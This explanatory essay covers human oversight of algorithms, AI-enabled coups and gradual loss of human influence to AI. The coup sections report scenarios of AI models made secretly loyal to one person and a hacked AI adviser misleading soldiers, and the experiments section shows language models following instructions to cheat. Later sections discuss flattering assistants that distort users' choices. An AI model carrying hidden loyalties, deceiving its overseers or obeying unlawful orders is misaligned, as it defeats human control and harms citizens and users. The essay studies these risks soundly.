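All of these rules assume that a decision would be safer or fairer if a person took a real part in it. Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms in government, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies. He argues from the research evidence that people are often unable to do what such policies require. They follow wrong outputs, and when they override a system they often make the result worse. He also argues that requiring human review reassures the public about systems that an agency could not have justified on their merits. Vendors and agencies can promote the system's accuracy but blame the reviewer whenever it goes wrong.

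The EDPS describes a case that fits this argument, although it does so to make a different point. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent recipients debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume. Anyone who asked about safeguards could still have been told, correctly, that people were responsible for validating the debts.

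The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that organisations install an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. She concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

Green wants to move the burden to the institution, and he does not conclude that software should run unsupervised. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the proposed human oversight works in practice. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

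### Four conditions for effective oversight

One possible answer to Green is to specify what a reviewer needs and accept nothing less. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), propose four conditions. The overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Self-control here means the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it out, which an exhausted or distracted person may lack. The EDPS adopts the four conditions in its 2025 guidance. It describes self-control as agency, the ability to override the system when appropriate, and makes organisations share the responsibility for meeting all four conditions.

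The guidance usefully asks organisations to presume that decisions are automated where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and to apply effective oversight accordingly. Green's objection is strongest when a person's mere presence counts as a safeguard. Under this presumption, a person's signature would not count as one until the organisation had shown that the person had real power to refuse. But the EDPS supervises EU institutions, not retail chains, and it states that the document offers no legal interpretation. A court would have to develop such a rule from Article 22, as the Amsterdam court partly did when it required Uber to prove that its human reviews were real.

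Part of the objection still holds, because the four conditions are necessary for effective oversight but may not be sufficient. For example, giving reviewers more information can make their decisions worse. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants using machine-learning recommendations. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often.

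Intentions are even harder to secure, because a reviewer with full power to correct an unfair list might not want to. The EDPS also reports a study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made recruitment and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that feature. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

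Green's proposal and the four conditions work better together. The conditions set out what an organisation has to establish, and Green's demand for evidence in advance prevents it from establishing them only on paper. Auditing and sampling, which the EDPS guidance lists among its practical approaches, could each produce some of that evidence. Experiments that vary what reviewers see, like those on hiring and bail, would produce more. Abolishing the duty of human review altogether would also have a drawback. Uber's drivers obtained their explanation because the legal test was whether a person had taken part, and the company could not show that one had.

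### The signing manager

The shop example shows how demanding the conditions are. In this version, managers who depart from the list must give written reasons and copy them to the area office, and the letters must go out the same afternoon.

| Condition | The branch manager's position | What head office could change |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | Can strike out a name, but head office reverses most changes | Let a reasoned change stand unless a named person gives reasons against it |
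| Access to information | Sees five names and scores, without the records or the other 35 employees | Provide the attendance records, the weights and the full ranking |
| Agency and self-control | Has a few hours, and expects trouble with the area office | Allow a week, and protect managers who disagree in good faith |
| Fitting intentions | Wants to meet the staffing target, and may also want to protect friends | Make accuracy and fairness part of the manager's job, and check a sample of decisions |

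On these facts, the manager clearly fails the second condition and probably the first and third. The fourth is uncertain, because a well-meaning manager and one who wanted to please head office would usually both sign. Under the EDPS presumption, the chain should treat the five dismissals as automated. A court could well reach the same result under the 2018 guidelines, because head office usually reverses the manager's changes, leaving the manager little actual influence. In California, from July 2027, the chain would have to show that the manager had corroborated each name, and a manager without the attendance records would struggle to do that from the scores alone.

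Head office controls everything in the right-hand column. The manager cannot extend the deadline or obtain the weights, so whether the manager legally counts as the decision-maker depends largely on other people's choices. A tribunal that questioned only the manager would learn how the review went but little about why.

If head office made all four changes, the manager would oversee the list effectively. With the full ranking, the manager could notice that the program had left off someone with a worse record, and could replace a name with good reason. But the finance director's decision that five people must go would still bind the branch, and the weights would still bind every manager who did not challenge them. None of the tests described here covers whether a person really decided the number or the weights, because each test begins with a decision about an individual, and the finance director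 chose a number without naming anyone.

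## Refusal by those who carry out orders as a limit on concentrated power

A retail chain that wants to dismiss five people needs a manager to sign the letters and perhaps a guard to collect the passes. A president who wants to shut down a parliament needs far more people, including officers to pass on the order, soldiers to surround the building, and officials to keep the ministries running afterwards. Barnard's view that an order works only if its recipients accept it therefore applies to governments as well. Some writers on AI worry that rulers will soon be able to do without that acceptance, either because machines will replace the people who carry out orders or because software will leave those people little room to resist.

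### Replacing soldiers and officials

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, argues for the first possibility. It starts from the observation that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. Any of these people can refuse or strike, which spreads power through society.

The next premise is that AI will surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and will control robots that can do a soldier's job. The last is that such systems could be loyal to one person. Developers could train this loyalty into them, so a ruler would not have to win and keep it as he does with a general. If these premises hold, one person could stage a coup without human supporters. The new ruler could then replace even close allies with machines, and strikes by workers would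 be much less effective.

The premise about capability is a forecast. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the danger depended on AI much more advanced than the systems that existed then. It also does not expect military AI to be loyal to one leader by default, because the public and legislators would press for systems that obey the law. But a head of state who commands the armed forces has a defensible reason to demand obedience from military robots. Engineers may not know what a robot should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. In a war, a government might deploy the robots before anyone settles the question.

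Loyalty could also be secret. In one of the report's scenarios, the head of an AI project tells the AI systems doing its research to make their successors secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on until the army buys machines that have it. The generals then have formal authority over their weapons, but he has effective authority, though they do not suspect him. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but Forethought considers this deception basic and easy to discover. It expects detection to become harder if auditors have weaker AI than the company they audit.

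A plotter might also hack the army's robots, or build a private force in automated factories with no workers to raise the alarm. The whole army would not have to consist of machines. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A leader could also do without robots by using AI to win elections, prosecute opponents selectively and replace the staff of an electoral commission.

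Several of the proposed safeguards put people back between the leader and the weapons. Junior officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general would still have to work through human subordinates. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could act only after several people had approved the order, and a court could have a veto. Forethought also recommends buying weapons from several independent developers and fitting them with a remote off-switch that does not rely on the AI's judgement. More tentatively, it suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Outside the military, it recommends audits for secret loyalties, security rules that bind senior executives, and wider access to the most capable systems.

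A leader planning a coup would try to remove these safeguards. Forethought replies that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract by itself, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. It also thinks that many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. That is plausible but hard to check, because leaders who never had one leave no record of what they would have done.

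### Directing officials more closely

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture by an American law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the presidency. Four extend what a president can do, through emergency powers, near-total enforcement of the law, mass persuasion, and military operations too fast and secret for Congress to oversee. The fifth concerns control over the nearly 3 million people who work for the executive branch, who keep their jobs in his account.

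The lecture's title refers to the unitary executive theory, the constitutional doctrine that all executive authority belongs to the president. American lawyers have mostly argued about what this means for the power to dismiss officials. Rozenshtein thinks the practical obstacles to presidential control were always greater than the legal ones. No president can follow what 400 agencies are doing, and career civil servants can delay a directive, misread it, resist it quietly or not know what the president wants.

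He expects AI to remove this obstacle in stages. Software would first monitor what officials write. A model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts would then check memos and recommendations against the president's priorities. It could also generate positions on matters the president had never considered, such as wetlands permits or the labelling of organic food. Staff would occasionally show the president a few of these positions to keep the model accurate.

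By Rozenshtein's account, only part of the first stage has happened. In January 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal employees an offer of deferred resignation, and the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort the replies. The department later asked employees what they had done that week and used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein infers that the same technology could be used to look for dissent, but he does not report that anyone has done so.

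Suppose an official drafts guidance on organic labels, a model marks it as contrary to the president's priorities, and the official rewrites it. The official's own view has made little difference, and the president has never heard of the guidance. The staff who chose the model's training texts may never have thought about organic food, but their choices could have changed the result.

The president's spot checks would do little to correct this. If the model gave 100,000 opinions a year and 2% were wrong by the president's own standards, a president who read 50 of them would see, on average, one of the 2,000 mistakes. Much of the authority that officials lost could go to the people who maintain the model, or to nobody in particular, instead of giving the president the complete control that Rozenshtein describes.

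Rozenshtein's account assumes less advanced technology than Forethought's, since he thinks today's tools can do most of what he describes and the rest is a few years away. It also involves less lawbreaking. A soldier ordered to arrest members of parliament can recognise the order as unlawful, but an official whose memo comes back with a comment has received no such order. Rozenshtein argues that these uses of AI fit comfortably within current constitutional doctrine.

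### The arithmetic of compliance

If a ruler needs n people to comply, and each refuses with probability r independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply is (1 − r)ⁿ. Replacing people lowers n and directing them more closely lowers r, and the two can help the ruler by about the same amount.

| People who must comply | Chance that each refuses | Chance that all comply |
|---|---|---|
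| 50 | 5% | 8% |
| 5 | 5% | 77% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 78% |

Replacing 45 of the 50 people with machines that always obey would move the ruler from the first row to the second. Directing people more closely would move the ruler to the third row if it made each person a tenth as likely to refuse. The second and third rows have such similar results because, when r is small, the chance depends almost entirely on n × r, the expected number of refusals. That number is 2.5 in the first row and 0.25 in the other two.

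The second and third rows differ in what happens after an order is carried out. If 50 officials go along with an order, any of them may later talk to a journalist or testify in court about it. A new government could also stop monitoring the officials within a day, but it would need much longer to recruit and train 45 soldiers.

The formula assumes that the ruler needs all 50. If 45 are enough, the chance of success with a refusal rate of 5% rises from 8% to 96%. Scattered refusals then hardly matter, as with the errands on RentAHuman.

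The other assumption, that people decide independently, fails when one refusal prompts others. Suppose the 50 people receive the order one after another and can see what the others did. Each has a 5% chance of refusing until somebody refuses, and a 50% chance after that. The ruler, who still needs only 45 of them, now succeeds about 13% of the time instead of 96%. When individuals are replaceable, much of the power of a refusal comes from making the next person more likely to refuse.

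Machines' responses to an order may be more closely correlated than people's. If 50 robots run on the same model and would all respond in the same way, they amount to one decision-maker. If the model has a 5% chance of refusing the ruler's order, there is a 95% chance that all 50 robots will comply. This is one reason to buy military systems from several developers, although systems from different companies may still share weaknesses.

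A cascade can start only if people learn that somebody has refused. Forethought notes that coups often succeed because they seem certain to, which discourages opposition. In one of its scenarios, a group of officers hacks the AI adviser that most of the military uses, and the adviser tells everyone at once that the coup already has broad support. The soldiers could still refuse, but each would expect to be the only one refusing.

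Delay can also be enough to limit a leader's power. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within a few hours, 190 lawmakers had got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end it. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, credited the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively. Rozenshtein expects AI to remove this kind of foot-dragging from government offices, and an army of obedient robots would have carried out Yoon's orders without it.

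### Experiments with dishonest and unfair instructions

Researchers cannot run experiments on coups, but they have tested whether people and language models carry out dishonest instructions. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which a player watches ten rolls of a die and reports the results. The player earns one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six earns six cents whatever the die showed.

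In the main comparison, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent who would report die rolls on their behalf. Another 975 people acted as agents and earned money for following the instructions, and the researchers gave the same kind of instructions to language models. A second set of experiments, with 869 human agents, replaced the die with a tax form. Participants had earned money by sorting numbers, and 35% of the income the agent declared went to the Red Cross.

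Both people and models nearly always obeyed instructions to be honest. Human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money. The models followed about 95% of these instructions in the die game and about 60% in the tax task. The gap remained when the instructions written for people and those written for machines were swapped.

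The four models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2023 or 2024. Companies have since replaced them, so these percentages are out of date. Köbis and colleagues also tried to make the models refuse. General reminders about fairness worked on GPT-4, but the other three mostly kept cheating in the die game. The most effective measure was a sentence at the end of the user's instruction that explicitly prohibited misreporting the die roll. A developer can write such a sentence more easily for a die game than for a coup, which may consist of many steps that look lawful.

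Two earlier experiments in the series, with 597 and 801 participants, examined the people who give the instructions. About 95% of those who reported their own die rolls were honest. Others used a dial to set how far a machine should favour profit over accuracy, and only about 15% chose full accuracy. The dial let them profit from lies without asking the machine to lie. A leader could likewise give a system a goal and leave it to find an unlawful way of reaching it, and then nobody would receive an unlawful order that they could refuse. Rahwan (2025), in *AI assistants encourage dishonesty*, counts 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants in the whole series.

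Other researchers reversed the roles in four online experiments published in 2023, in which a total of 1,701 people received unfair orders from either a human or an AI supervisor. In the first three, participants played a personnel officer who had to recommend a pay cut for an employee. After their first recommendation, the supervisor told them to cut the pay by $4,151 because the employee was a single parent and would probably take more sick days.

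The researchers measured how far each participant moved from their first recommendation towards the supervisor's figure. In the first experiment, participants moved 31% of the way on average for a human supervisor and 24% for an AI. Someone who first suggested a cut of $1,000 would end at about $1,980 with a human supervisor and $1,760 with an AI. In the fourth experiment, participants believed they were setting a real person's bonus, and they moved 40% of the way for a human and 29% for an AI.

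The difference may have little to do with whether the supervisor is a machine. When the researchers described the human supervisor as poor at empathy and planning, participants followed that supervisor no more than they followed the AI. The averages also do not show how many people refused, because the average is the same whether everyone complies halfway or half obey completely and half ignore the order.

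The two sets of experiments suggest that a ruler would meet slightly more resistance if an AI passed orders on to people, and much less if an AI carried them out instead of people. The officials Rozenshtein describes might not show even the slight extra resistance, because they would know that the software was acting for the president.

None of these figures can be used for r in the formula. The participants worked online for small sums and could earn at most 60 cents from the ten rolls. They faced no commander and no prison sentence. They also decided alone, and Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks had no social component, so the experiments could not have produced a cascade.

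### Executors who obeyed

History gives reasons to doubt that the people who carry out orders are much of a safeguard. In July 1942, the commander of a German reserve police battalion told his men that they were to shoot Jewish residents of the Polish village of Józefów, and offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted before the shooting began. Others dropped out during the day, but the battalion killed at least 1,500 people.

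About 2% of the men refused (a dozen of 500), whereas most people in the die game refused to cheat fully for a stranger's gain. The seriousness of an act is evidently a poor guide to how many people will refuse it, because comradeship, fear of seeming weak and years of propaganda can matter more. The commander also did not need all 500 men to comply. The formula would give him almost no chance of complete compliance, yet the massacre went ahead because other men did the shooting.

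Rulers can also choose their subordinates. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, participants who could choose an agent based on past reports preferred dishonest ones, whether human or machine. A president who promotes only loyal officers lowers the refusal rate even without AI.

Forethought's argument can still hold despite these cases, because it does not require that people usually refuse. A ruler whose subordinates might refuse has to spend time choosing, persuading and watching them, and may give up a plan that too few of them would support. Obedient machines free the ruler from these constraints. But the cases do weaken any proposal that relies only on having humans present. An officer who commands ten autonomous weapons is a check on a general only if the officer can find out what an order is for and can refuse it without being ruined.

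### Bias, corruption and elected governments

The freedom that lets an official refuse an unlawful order can also let them take a bribe or treat one group worse than another. Rozenshtein acknowledges that AI can reduce bias and improve public services, and that consistent software could be more accurate and more just than millions of fallible officials. For example, the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did more harm than good, on average, with their overrides.

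Refusal can also harm democracy, as when officers refuse to obey an elected government and stage a coup. A voter may also ask why unelected staff should be able to delay a policy that won an election. The US Supreme Court has made a similar argument for presidential control, because only the president and vice president are elected by the whole nation. Rozenshtein observes that this reasoning would logically end in a model that applied the president's preferences everywhere, a conclusion he calls absurd.

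One of his replies is that legislators wrote harsh penalties expecting officials to ignore most minor offences. If inspectors catch one offender in twenty, a $1,000 fine costs offenders $50 on average. Software that caught everyone would make the same law twenty times as severe without any legislator voting for the change. More broadly, he asks whether bureaucratic friction is "a feature, not a bug" because it protects citizens from tyranny.

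That reply does not settle how much friction a country needs. Some friction protects nobody, such as a year's delay in processing a permit. A government could reduce officials' discretion over routine cases and still protect their right to refuse. For example, a tax office could let software choose whom to audit under published rules, and bar managers from punishing an inspector who refused to audit the president's opponents without evidence. The EU's Platform Work Directive already gives similar protection to people who override a platform's software.

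Such protections need a government that will respect them. Rozenshtein considers requiring human approval for critical decisions, but warns that approval could become a formality. A president could also veto such a law, interpret it narrowly or classify the system it covers. He says he is more confident in his diagnosis than in his remedies.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Machines need not be more obedient than people. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that before a government gives AI agents official power, it should verify that they will obey the law even when instructed not to. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) defend this idea at greater length in *Law-Following AI*, which focuses on agents that do computer work as competently as human experts. Such agents could do things that would be illegal if a person did them.

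If robots could be made to refuse unlawful orders, automation could strengthen the check that Forethought fears losing. Robots have no pensions to lose and are not subject to peer pressure. An army's robots that refused 99% of unlawful orders would be a far more reliable check than the policemen at Józefów were.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains that the proposal would also give AI agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. A court could then find that an agent itself had broken the law, but a legal duty alone would not make the agent refuse an order. Whether it refuses depends on its training, and earlier models did not refuse reliably in the experiments with dishonest instructions. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a later report by supporters and other scholars, still calls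 the technology only "plausibly desirable".

Someone also has to decide what the law requires when people disagree about it. Forethought considers three approaches and finds a danger in each. A system could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but the author might have intentions that the text doesn't reveal. It could predict how a court would rule, but then the judges could seize power themselves, whereas today an army would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed the right to govern. Or it could judge for itself which reading is reasonable, but someone might find a loophole that the system accepts. Effective authority would lie with the developer in the first case and the court in the second. In the third, perhaps nobody would hold it until someone found a loophole. The report most firmly recommends testing systems on a huge number of difficult cases, including absurd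 ones, before anyone relies on them.

A leader could also keep rewording a request for an unlawful act until a system agrees. If the system refuses 90% of these requests and each answer is independent of the last, there is about a 90% chance that it will agree at least once in 22 attempts. A human officer would remember the earlier requests and might warn somebody after a few. Developers could narrow this difference by keeping logs and having the system alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup, as Forethought recommends.

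Armies may not want AI systems that can refuse orders. According to Forethought, today's military AI only follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. Commanders may be reluctant to trust a weapon that can refuse an order in battle, especially if an enemy could trick it into refusing.

Requiring machines to obey the law also doesn't prevent harm that the law allows. Rozenshtein's president may break no law by running every memo through a model, and Forethought notes that inserting a secret loyalty into an AI system may not be illegal. A ruler who controls the legislature can change the law before giving the order. A soldier can refuse a lawful order that seems monstrous and accept the punishment, but a machine that refused only unlawful orders would carry it out. Putting human officers in command of small groups of weapons would preserve the chance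 of such a refusal, though orders would take longer to reach the weapons.

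## Loss of human influence without a seizure of power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no person or machine tries to take it. Organisations would hand decisions to AI one at a time, each for a sensible reason, and most office-holders could keep their titles throughout.

### How institutions could stop depending on people

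Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies and governments mostly serve people because they need people. Citizens steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but the paper gives more weight to the influence people have without trying to use it. Employers need workers and have to pay them, and workers spend their pay on things they want. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, which has given them a reason to educate people and extend their rights. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a state without it.

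Competition could push people out of decisions. A company whose managers check every choice may lose business to a faster one that lets software decide. Governments face similar pressure from rival states and from the cost of staff. If a job seems likely to be automated, employers stop paying for training and young people choose other careers, so fewer people can do the job by the time the software arrives.

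Once institutions need people less, they have less reason to respond to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies loses little if its citizens strike. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar revenue and can become more independent of their citizens. The comparison has limits, because Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

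A remedy in one area can also weaken people in another. Suppose the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People can then afford food and rent, but they rely for that income on a government that no longer needs them.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably and vote regularly, but voters and even politicians no longer influence major decisions. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs. The paper's argument is based on incentives and history, not on measurements of a loss that has already happened. By its own figures, labour's share of American GDP had stayed near 60% for over a century.

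### A ministry that approves AI-drafted budgets

Suppose a transport ministry's budget has 2,000 lines. Each year, 50 trained analysts spend three months drafting 40 lines each, or about 13 hours per line. The ministry then buys a system that drafts the whole budget overnight.

In the first year, the analysts check every line and correct many of them. But other ministries have bought similar systems, and the finance ministry soon expects drafts within two weeks. When analysts retire, the minister doesn't replace them, because the budgets arrive on time. Regional offices learn to write requests in the form the software handles best. After eight years, ten analysts remain, and each has about 24 minutes per line.

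| Office-holder | Formal authority throughout | Position after eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Budget analyst | Correct a line | Approves 200 lines in two weeks |
| Head of the budget office | Reject the draft | Has too few staff to prepare another |
| Minister | Sign and present the budget | Chooses among three versions from the system |
| Member of parliament | Vote on the budget | Relies on another AI system to summarise it |

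Nobody described in the table has lost a right or broken a rule. In the first year, an analyst who disagreed with a line could study it and change it, but after eight years, an analyst may not learn enough about a line to disagree with it.

The system also controls which options the minister sees, and all three versions may close the same railway line. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a similar problem in careers and other life decisions.

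### When taking authority back becomes too costly

A minister who signs the draft budget every year may simply not use their right to reject it, or may no longer be able to. The right is usable only if someone could prepare a different budget before the money ran out.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar distinction for humanity as a whole. It does not count delegation alone as permanent disempowerment, because people may still be able to replace the system or change the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent when people have no realistic way to restore their influence.

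To draft the budget by hand again, the ministry would need to train more analysts. Suppose training takes two years and each experienced analyst can train three newcomers at a time. With 13 analysts left, the ministry can have 52 within two years, which is enough. With 12, it can have only 48, so it needs a second round of training, for a total of four years. With three, it needs six years, and with none, it has nobody to train the newcomers.

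If ministers usually stay in office for three years, no minister can expect to restore the old arrangement once the number of analysts falls from 13 to 12. That could happen when one analyst retires, and nobody might notice its importance. A parliament willing to pay for four years of training could still reverse the change, so whether reversal is "too costly" depends on who is deciding and how long they have. During the training, the ministry would have to keep using the system it wanted to replace.

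The ministry could keep the right usable by having people draft part of the budget every year. Thirteen analysts drafting 40 lines each would write 520, about a quarter of the total. That would use up some of the savings, and the finance ministry might object. Kulveit and colleagues see this problem in any rule that requires human oversight, because the incentive to get around the rule grows with the value it sacrifices. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps.

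### People who act on Claude's judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for a related loss in individuals. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. For example, a person commenting on a plan to clear a forest might wrongly believe the forest is scrubland, feel pressure to care less about it than they really do, or send an AI-drafted comment that misstates their view. Taking advice or losing a skill does not count by itself.

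A small Claude model first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. If the rating was at least moderate, Opus also checked for signs that the distortion had happened. For example, someone who had sent a message drafted by Claude might return and say "it wasn't me". One sign of distorted beliefs was that the person had acted on a false belief.

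The rates of severe potential below come from Anthropic's summary of the study, and the others from the paper.

| What the conversation might distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

Signs of distorted actions were slightly more common than severe potential for distortion because the researchers also looked for these signs in conversations with moderate potential. About 1 conversation in 113 had moderate potential, and about 2% of the moderate and severe cases combined showed signs of distorted actions.

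Users mostly asked for this kind of help. They wanted to know what to do or what to write to a partner, and they accepted the answer with little resistance. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The paper's text puts the rate there at about 8%, while a chart in Anthropic's summary puts it at 9.5%. The rate was below 1% for software development.

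Sharma and colleagues think the true rates of distortion are probably higher, because a person who regrets a message may never tell Claude. The first filter also missed about one in ten conversations with moderate or severe ratings. But regret is an imperfect sign of distortion, since people sometimes regret a message that accurately expressed their values but was badly received. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

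The study covers one week and one company's consumer product, and it treats each conversation separately. Anthropic acknowledges elsewhere that AI companies often choose the questions for the usage studies they publish. It has piloted a programme in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude usage.

These rates are weak evidence of whether institutions have lost control. A person who lets Claude write to an ex-partner can still write the next message alone, but the ministry cannot draft its next budget without AI, even if none of its analysts' conversations showed any distortion. An analyst who asks an AI to draft a line on road repairs is doing technical work, may understand the roads well, and may never regret the result. The ministry's loss is visible in its payroll, which no longer includes enough people to do the work without AI.

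Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If those teams' output departs from what their human members value, more of the economy's work would then do so too. The study did not examine what organisations produced, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Whether a system can hold authority of its own

Suppose the ministry's drafts cut repairs to small bridges for six years. The system has learned from past budgets that parliament tends to fund requests with long justifications, and bridge engineers write short ones. The cuts do not serve the minister, who has promised to repair the bridges, or the finance ministry, which wants to avoid expensive emergency closures, or the software company, which wants a satisfied customer.

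One answer is that the system itself holds the authority. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They call this a "functional, not ontological, claim", meaning that it concerns what the systems do and does not require them to be conscious or persons. On their account, such systems make consequential decisions, coordinate activity and limit people's choices, much as states and companies do.

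Treating the budgeting software as an actor would give a regulator a reason to examine it even if nobody had misused it. But this view explains the cuts less well, because the software had no policy on bridges and was repeating a pattern in how engineers write. The software also cannot answer questions in parliament or resign, and calling it an actor could hide the people who can, as the label "AI boss" did at Andon Market.

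Another answer is that the system's owners hold authority through it, as labour-process scholars argue about workplace software. The ministry chose the system and the past budgets it learned from, and could have compared the drafts with the minister's promise. But it seems to have neglected its authority rather than used it, since it would have rejected the cuts if it had noticed them.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt described a third possibility in *On Violence* (1970). She called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody", an intricate system of offices in which nobody is responsible for what happens. She thought it could be the most tyrannical kind of government, because no one is left to answer for what it does. Arendt was writing about human officials, but her description fits the bridges well. Nobody decided to neglect them, although the analysts approved the cuts, the minister signed them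 and parliament voted for them.

"Nobody" can also be a convenient excuse, and Arendt rejected it as a legal defence. Writing about the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised deportations to Nazi death camps, she argued that a court judges a person, not the system in which he was a cog.

As with workplace software, trying to correct the mistake can help decide between these answers. If the minister's order to fund the bridges works, the owners had the authority all along. If it fails because nobody knows what to change and too few people can draft the lines by hand, the owners have lost authority and nobody has gained it. If the system kept finding new ways to move the money elsewhere, whatever rule the minister added, its behaviour would be adapting to defeat the correction. Calling the system an actor would explain that behaviour when the other answers could not, but nothing in the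 bridge example requires this explanation.

### Whether people could take decisions back

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes, is the most detailed criticism of Kulveit and colleagues. The critic accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that if AI systems earn none either, all income goes to the people who own capital. The critic adds that the heads of leading states and AI companies would keep their formal power. These leaders could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to coordinate.

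On this view, power would probably become extremely concentrated among a few people, which is also the danger in AI-enabled coups. Everyone would lose power only if AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers and users did not share. The critic guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

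Kulveit replied in the comments that formal power can stop conferring real power. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in His Majesty's name, but the king no longer has much say in how the money is raised or spent. Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI would serve. If it served the state as an institution, the state's leaders might end up approving whatever the AI produced. If it served the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship.

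Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The monarchy is therefore a poor precedent for a loss without a struggle, but it is still a good example of an office whose name stayed on decisions long after others had begun to make them.

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a short blog response, asks when humans were ever in control. It also expects competing AI systems and owners to check one another, and sees no reason why AI systems in China and America would collude against people. Kulveit and colleagues do not assume collusion. In the ministry, analysts disappeared because many offices responded to the same deadlines and costs. The question about control is fairer, but human influence can shrink even if it was always modest, and Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions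 have broadly served what people want.

The critic also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. People would understand it better as it developed and could use AI to help solve it. Courts and governments have already taken some decisions back from software. Poland dropped its profiling of unemployed people after a constitutional ruling, and Australia abandoned Robodebt after a legal challenge. But Polish job centres still had clerks who could interview people and choose what help to offer. Their case shows that an institution can recover authority while it still has people able to exercise it. If only 12 analysts remained at the ministry, voters who elected a government to take back its budget would have to wait four years, about a full parliamentary term, for that to happen.

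Leaders may also prefer not to act. One of the paper's co-authors suggested in the same discussion that some would accept wealth and power for the next hundred years and let AI take over afterwards. Each leader who did so would put pressure on the others to follow. Both this suggestion and the critic's expectation that leaders would coordinate are speculation about motives.

The critic's strengthened version of the theory depends on AI companies no longer giving truthful advice. Customers might prefer assistants that flattered them, so companies would sell those, and few people would hear a warning in time. The critic found this more convincing than expected but still thought it unlikely on the necessary scale. Sharma and colleagues have some evidence that customers have such preferences. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favourably than average,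 although ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values. A company that trained its assistant on immediate ratings could therefore reward advice that people later regretted.

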